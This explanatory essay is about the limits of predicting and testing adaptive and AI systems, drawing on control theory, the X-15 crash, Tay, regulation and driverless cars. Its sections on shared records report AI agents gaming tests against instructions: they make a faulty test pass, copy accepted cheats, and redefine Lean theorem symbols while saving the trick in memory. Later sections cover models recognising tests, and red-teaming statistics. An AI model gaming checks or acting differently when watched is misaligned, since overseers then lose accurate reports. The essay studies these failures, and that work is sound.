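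At about 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections pushed in the wrong direction and the oscillation grew. At about 1.3 cycles per second, the output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's settings drifted until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect but took longer. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. The reactor follows a similar rule, so doubling the heat from the pipe would shorten the ten days to two and a half.

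They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treats their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and discusses explanations and remedies for this and other failures. One common remedy is to stop adapting when the deviation is small enough to be noise. Another is to cap k. With a cap of 30, the example reactor would settle 0.03 degrees above its target and never begin to swing. But the engineers would have to know that a is well below 30, which the original proof did not require.

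Anderson also discusses a difficulty that applies to learning systems more generally. When engineers fit a model of a machine while one controller is running, the model may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. If the controller then adapts using that model, it may move outside that range.

### The X-15 crash

Between 1961 and 1967, NASA and the US Air Force flew one of their three X-15 rocket planes with an adaptive controller. The plane climbed from ordinary air to the edge of space and back, so the effect of moving a control surface changed greatly within minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain, the strength of its corrections, until the system began to oscillate slightly, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small.

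The controller worked well on most of the 65 flights. Its designers did not need to know the plane's aerodynamics accurately in advance, and it damped unwanted motion during re-entry earlier than the fixed controllers in the other two planes did. In a simulator, it kept the plane manageable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not have flown it unaided.

The method depended on detecting small oscillations. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide these oscillations, and the controller then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. NASA reports that the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

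On 15 November 1967, the plane broke up in flight and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the plane's electrical system. The plane slowly drifted off its heading and later went into a spin. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the plane started to break up.

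Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the plane. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the controller off when he took manual control, but his workload was extremely high and some of his instruments were unreliable. Ground staff had clear signs of malfunction and could have ended the mission early. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise stresses that the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions. The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the accident but did not start it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

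Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, 2008) simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of its original controller. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, spun and dived, much like the real one, but never came out of the spin. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

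Dydek and colleagues infer that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Their simulation does not support so strong a claim. The fault they simulated was a loss of effectiveness in the control surfaces, which they had designed the controller to handle. The real fault also misled the pilot, and no proof about the controller covers that. Engineers did not abandon the idea, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's design.

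### Following the best of several experts

The proofs in adaptive control assume an equation for the environment. A *regret bound*, which limits how much worse a learner does than the best fixed choice in hindsight, can hold without one. In the standard setting, a learner follows one of N advisers, called *experts*, in each round. It then observes the loss, between 0 and 1, that each expert's advice would have incurred.

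The *weighted-experts* method gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. It picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, so it picks experts with heavy losses less and less often.

The bound follows from the sum of the weights. Let L be the learner's expected total loss over T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best expert.

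1. The total starts at N and ends at no less than the best expert's own weight, e^(−ηL*).
2. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). This is a form of Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Over all the rounds, e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
4. Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2).

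For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the excess loss is at most about 107, so if the best expert loses 2,000, the learner can expect to lose at most about 2,107. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the losses, as long as the opponent can't see the learner's random choice before setting that round's losses.

We cannot tell from the bound which actions the learner will take. Suppose that nine experts never lose and the tenth always does. With the η above, the learner will follow the tenth about two and a half times on average before its weight becomes negligible. That is a tiny loss over 10,000 rounds, but even one of those mistakes would be serious if the tenth expert's advice were to give a patient a fatal dose.

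The bound also doesn't show how much harm a loss represents. If the worst outcome in a round costs a million pounds, a loss of 1 stands for that amount, and the bound allows an excess of 107 million pounds. Designers who want a limit on harm have to remove the dangerous options before the learner starts.

A less obvious gap appears when the learner's choices affect later losses. Imagine a learner and a partner who each cooperate or cheat in every round. The partner cooperates at first and from then on copies the learner's previous move. The learner's losses are:

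| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.3 | 1 |
| Learner cheats | 0 | 0.7 |

The learner loses 0.3 less by cheating, whatever the partner does in that round, so the weighted-experts method soon cheats almost every time. A learner that always cheats loses about 7,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is zero, because it would have lost about 10,000 by cooperating against the moves the partner actually made. But if it had cooperated throughout, the partner would have done the same, and the learner would have lost only 3,000. Regret compares the learner with alternatives in the circumstances its own behaviour produced, so low regret does not show that the behaviour was wise.

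### Learners that try to predict each other

The copying partner follows a fixed rule that an observer could discover, but prediction is harder when the other party is learning too. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. For a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the true one. This happens because a player acts on its prediction, and the opponent sees the action and may change its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

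The game of matching pennies illustrates the problem. Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna expects Ben to show heads, she shows heads too. If Ben foresees this, he shows tails, and Anna's prediction is wrong. No pair of definite choices suits both of them. Both can predict correctly only if they choose at random with exactly the right probabilities, and neither can work these out without knowing what the other stands to gain.

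Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the unpredictability of rational agents among the proved limits that matter for AI. The result, a theorem by Foster and Young, is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only players who predict each other solely from observed actions. An outsider with both players' programs, their random numbers and the rules of the game could predict every move by running a copy of the match.

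An average can also be easy to predict when single moves are not. If Anna and Ben both use the weighted-experts method for 10,000 rounds, each can expect to lose at most 59 more rounds than the better of their two fixed choices would have lost. At least one of Anna's fixed choices would have lost no more than 5,000 rounds, so she can expect to lose at most 5,059. The same holds for Ben, so each can expect to win between 4,941 and 5,059 rounds. This works because one player's loss is the other's gain. In games where both can lose, two learners may settle into very different patterns depending on how they start.

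### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016 and intended it to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

The developers had tested Tay with varied groups of users and had prepared for some kinds of abuse. They could also draw on experience with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that had talked with millions of people in China without comparable trouble. Microsoft later attributed the trouble with Tay to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. The test users had not been trying to corrupt Tay, so their conversations were poor evidence of how it would behave with people who were.

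It is uncertain how much Tay's learning was to blame. Users produced some of its worst messages by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not publish enough detail for outsiders to separate these messages from those that reflected a lasting change in the system.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A system's behaviour can change in use even if its weights do not. Vaid found that most AI agents cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, in experiments that used only released models with fixed weights. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain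 if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents in teams could also open a file with their teammates' earlier programs, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. By editing this file, Vaid could change one thing at a time. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, behaved very differently depending on what it had read:

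| What the agent had read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with an accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

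The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences have two likely explanations, and both may be right. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why it matters so much. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. Every network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Not all of this cheating was copied. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates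 fail the test, and none did when the record was empty.

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The cheating rate was then 39%, compared with 32% when the notes came from agents that had seen an empty record. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on the text the agent could see at the time.

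Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. The effect is therefore not inevitable, though Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. To forecast how often a model will cheat in a company, a developer would also need to know what the agents around it will write.

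### How AI systems in use adapt

In late 2026, most large language models run with frozen weights between releases, but the systems built around them adapt in several ways.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| *Context*: the text the model is currently working with | Usually until the conversation or task ends | One user, or a team of agents with a shared record |
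| *Stored memory*: notes and files that the system saves and reads again later | Until someone deletes or replaces them | One user, or every agent that reads the same store |
| *Continued training*: the weights themselves | Until a later update reverses it | Everyone who uses the new version |

Stored memory can preserve a behaviour that would otherwise end with the conversation. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case from September 2026. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a program checks each proof. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the theorem's symbols without changing its text. It recorded the trick in its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other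 agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon had supposed solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

If a model's weights are frozen and a note in its memory files changes its behaviour, a developer who has kept the context, the memory files and the random numbers can replay the case exactly, find out which note caused the change, and delete it. Predicting the next case is harder, because what will be in the model's memory depends on work it hasn't done yet.

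Continued training changes the system for everyone. Developers usually collect data from use, train a new version and test it before release, which takes weeks or months, but some work much faster. In 2025, the makers of the coding tool Cursor described how they used data on whether users accepted suggestions to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and released new versions throughout the day. Companies that recommend videos or choose advertisements have long retrained their systems on the latest clicks. The clicks depend on what the previous version showed people, so these systems partly create their own training data.

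### Rules for medical devices that change

Medical regulators have had to decide what approval means when a device may change afterwards. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule would make frequent retraining impractical, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device.

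Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, a manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs a review. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems that go on learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first one.

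The regulator in this arrangement approves limits on future versions and a test that each version must pass, rather than trying to predict their weights. For example, a manufacturer of a system that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it for new types of camera and release a new version only if it finds at least 180 of 200 diseased eyes in a test.

Such a plan guarantees less the more versions the manufacturer tests. A version that really finds only 88% of diseased eyes has a little over a one in five chance of passing this test by luck. If the manufacturer tries ten versions of that quality, each on 200 new patients, the chance that at least one passes is more than 90%. A test strict enough for a single approval may therefore be too weak for a device that changes every month, unless the plan also limits the number of attempts or requires larger tests.

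## What tests can show about untested situations

A regulator that approves a retrained device because the device found 180 of 200 diseased eyes is inferring how it will perform on patients not yet examined. The inference rests on four assumptions: the tested version is the one people will use, the test cases are a fair sample of later ones, the results are independent of one another, and the testers notice every failure. If all four hold, statistics gives exact limits on what a test can establish. A fair sample is especially hard to get in an open environment.

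### What a clean record establishes

Suppose that a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of other uses. It then passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

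After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that limit still allows 300 failures a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public collections of harmful requests that developers use to test chatbots, including AdvBench, which has 520 requests. If a chatbot answers none of the 520 harmfully, its rate of harmful answers to requests of this kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is good evidence against a rate of 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean result. It is poor evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because one with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time.

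These figures assume that the test results are independent. But test writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests then count as about 2,900 independent tests, and the limit rises from 300 failures a day to about 1,000.

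Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so testing one answer per request can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for the model Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same request only 92.5% of the time.

Running more tests does not make up for an unrepresentative sample. Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on failures with another mix, unless people have some reason to link the two. If every test is in English, a system could pass 10,000 of them and still fail on every message in Portuguese.

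### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft need far lower failure rates than chatbots. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that may fail during a ten-hour flight with a probability of only one in a billion. On average, such software runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers who run several copies at once will see the first failure sooner:

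| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the software fails on average no more than once in a given number of hours, the testers would need to run it for three times that many hours without a failure.

Engineers usually repair software during testing, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend in failures could be used to avoid most of the waiting. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Software that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

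Backup programs do not solve the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every input, and each fails on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 3 inputs in 100 million. But if 1% of each program's failures are common to all three, they will fail together on one input in a million, over 30 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. There is little reason to assume it for learning systems, since the 100 copies of BERT all made hundreds of the same mistakes.

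Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions and can run quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected time until the first failure falls to 1.3 years. A company can also speed up testing by running a million copies of a language model. But someone has to judge whether each output is right, and this often takes longer than producing it. For the lowest failure rates, engineers therefore also need other evidence, such as a formal proof or a separate device that limits what the software can do.

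### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. In *red-teaming*, experts try to make a model misbehave and choose each new attempt in light of the earlier ones. Kaur shows that the value of an unsuccessful search depends on how often the same search would succeed against safe and unsafe models. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

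(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

Suppose a search for harmful behaviour would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by 9. With a fixed set of requests, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But if the search would succeed against 85% of safe models, finding nothing multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Developers can estimate how often a search succeeds against unsafe models by trying it on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur says that almost none publish the result.

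A search may find a failure without showing how often it will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how often failures will occur from tests in which none do. Their method uses a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a model's answer shows a given behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. Researchers can calculate this probability for a specific harmful text without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token. For harmful answers in general, they have to sample many answers to each prompt.

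Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that in many cases

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ Q by three quarters.

| One prompt in | −log₁₀ Q | Chance of a harmful answer, Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
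| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in twenty.

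Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

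A tenfold error is large, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a problem in the first week of use or not for years. However, the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas large chatbots answer billions.

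*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the methods above from those that estimate the probability of a rare event directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a direct method, which alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and corrects for the change. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have had only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

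Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, their method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers so far. It therefore needs only a few hundred answers in total, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. However, the prompts come from an artificial random process, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially when the researchers changed that process. They therefore offer their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as forecasts of how often users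 will see the behaviour.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out mathematically how much an observer can infer about an agent when the environment itself changes. They describe the agent as if it had an *internal model*, a set of causal rules from which it works out what each action would lead to. They generously assume that this model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action in the familiar environment, that the agent always picks the action with the best expected result, and that the observer has unlimited records of what each action led to.

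Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease. Blood pressure also affects the disease. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only a patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two internal models the AI might have.

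| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | What works without the second drug (both models) | What works with it, under model 1 | What works with it, under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Success rate of A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
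| **Success rate of B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit every observation the observer could make without the second drug, so more records from the familiar environment would not distinguish them. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. Once everyone takes the second drug, an AI with model 1 will choose B and an AI with model 2 will choose A.

The observer can still work out how far apart the treatments might be. B works for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, and might work for nobody else. A works for type 4 and might also work for types 2, 3 and 5, which would make 80%. B could therefore be as much as 40 percentage points worse than A or, by the same reasoning, as much as 80 points better. Because this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

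Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule one out. In a case like this one, let q be the share of patients who already have good blood pressure. Let a and b be the shares of all patients who have good blood pressure and whom A and B, respectively, cure. The AI will certainly not choose A if

b − a > 1 − q.

The observer can predict that the AI will choose B only if B's observed advantage among patients already in the new condition is larger than the share of patients nobody has seen in it. The example fails this test, because 0.4 − 0.2 is less than 0.6. In a clinic where 90% of patients have good blood pressure, with b = 0.6 and a = 0.3, the difference of 0.3 would exceed 0.1, and every internal model that fits the records would lead to B. With more than two treatments, the observer might be unable to predict the choice but still able to show that the AI will never pick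 a particular dangerous treatment.

Weaker assumptions give wider ranges. If the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure), B could be anywhere from 55 points worse to 88 points better in the AI's internal model. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that is only correlated with the patient's health, like the CoinRun agents that learned to go right. If nobody knows how strong that correlation is, no choice can be ruled out. The same is true if the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how they changed. Records from several environments narrow the range.

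The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour in the old environment alone. A developer who has the weights can often learn more by telling a copy of the AI that a patient takes the second drug and seeing which treatment it chooses. The theorem therefore matters most when people have only a record of behaviour, or when developers cannot reproduce a situation or have not thought of it.

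### Evidence from inside the agent

Someone who knew which internal model the medical AI had could predict its choice. One way to find out is to train a *probe*, a small program that reads a fact about the situation, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from the network's internal activity. Researchers then change the activity to represent a different fact and check whether the network's actions change to match. For a patient with poor blood pressure, they could make the medical AI's activity represent good blood pressure and see which treatment it picks.

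When researchers train a probe to find knowledge in a network, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. A probe may also need retraining when the environment changes, which is just when a forecaster would want to rely on it.

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent, however it was built, must contain a *world model* if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. A world model is information from which one can calculate how likely each action is to lead to each result. One can extract this information by giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing which it pursues.

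Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with some probability we don't know. We ask it to make 100 attempts, and to signal beforehand whether it is aiming for more than 50 successes or at most 50. A competent robot will choose the likelier outcome. We then repeat the test with other numbers in place of 50. If the robot switches its choice at about 70, its attempts must succeed about 70% of the time.

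The error in a probability P obtained in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. With δ = 0.1, it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would. For an event with probability P = 0.5, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when n is 101, and 0.75 points when n is 10,001. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the error at n = 101 can be up to 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and still have a poor model of rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

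In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that the environment's rules stay fixed. It also shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The extracted model would not show which internal model the AI has in the medical example either, because it describes how the familiar environment works, and both possible internal models are the same in that respect. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also prove that nothing can be extracted from an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step, such as choosing one treatment. Their method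 is more promising for agents that carry out long tasks, where it could show what an agent expects its actions to lead to, though a forecaster would still need to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Predicting success from demands and abilities

To predict only whether a system will succeed at a new task, a forecaster may not need a model of its internal workings. They can rate each test question on several demands, such as specialist knowledge and the number of reasoning steps, instead of recording one average score. The system's results then show its *ability profile*, meaning how much of each demand it can handle. The forecaster rates the new task's demands and compares them with this profile.

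A simple version gives the chance of coping with one demand as

1/(1 + e^(−2(ability − demand))).

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 for reasoning and 3 for knowledge, and must meet both demands of a question to answer it correctly. On a legal question rated 3 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge, it has an 88% chance of meeting each demand, and so a 78% chance of answering correctly. Another legal question needs the same reasoning but is rated 5 for knowledge. The model has only a 1.8% chance of meeting that knowledge demand, so its chance of answering correctly is under 2%. A forecaster who knew only that the model gets 60% of legal questions right would give both questions the same chance.

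This approach can work for untested tasks, as long as they combine familiar demands in new ways. It suits systems like the imaginary self-driving cars whose success depends on fog and winding roads. It fails when success depends on something the ratings leave out. For example, ratings of vocabulary and sentence length would not have identified the copies of BERT that ignored word order. An ability profile also doesn't show whether an agent that can complete a task honestly will cheat instead, because it describes only what a system can do.

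### Systems that recognise tests

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, in which case the tests are not a fair sample of real use. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of 10,000 tests. Only the other 500 provide evidence about real use. If the model passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 in 500, rather than 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that raises the limit from 300 failures a day to 6,000. If the model recognises every test, passing them all gives no limit, however many tests of the same kind are added. Making the tests harder to recognise increases the number that provide evidence about real use.

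*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last answer, and has the new model write its own. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all the examples in traditional test sets as tests.

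The replayed conversations are also a fairer sample of what users ask. OpenAI used them to predict how often several models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Much of the error came from replays that did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as web searches whose results change. OpenAI expects this to be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what users ask.

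The method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but such a behaviour could still occur almost five times a day in a model that handles a million messages a day. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask of a more capable model. The evidence that models do not recognise the replays comes from their own answers and written reasoning, so a model that recognised a replay without mentioning it would look the same as one that was unaware.

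## How predictions from testing have fared in practice

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were typically within a factor of 1.5 of what happened after release. Companies rarely publish such comparisons. They mostly write detailed accounts when something has gone wrong, so the published cases contain far more surprises than a random sample of releases would. These cases can illustrate how testing fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

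### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Showing a real improvement takes much longer:

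| Outcome | Miles without a single case, to show a rate no higher than human drivers' | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, and that regulators would have to accept some uncertainty.

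Waymo's self-driving cars collected most of their miles by carrying passengers. The company began with safety drivers in the cars, removed them first in the suburbs of Phoenix, and later expanded to denser cities. Its engineers knew the whole design and had the finished weights, but they still needed this driving record to find out how often the cars would crash. In 2025, researchers mostly from Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the company had published data on 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark.

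The expectation that these cars would crash less than people has therefore held up well on the roads where Waymo operates. The difference is much larger than 20%, so detecting it took far fewer miles than a 20% difference would have. Deaths are still too rare for the same comparison, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in four chance of having none.

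A good average did not show how the cars would behave in particular situations. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. At least five of them happened after a software update meant to prevent this. Waymo then recalled its software.

That month, a power cut turned off many traffic lights in San Francisco. A Waymo car can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked streets. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because the problem came from the size of the fleet.

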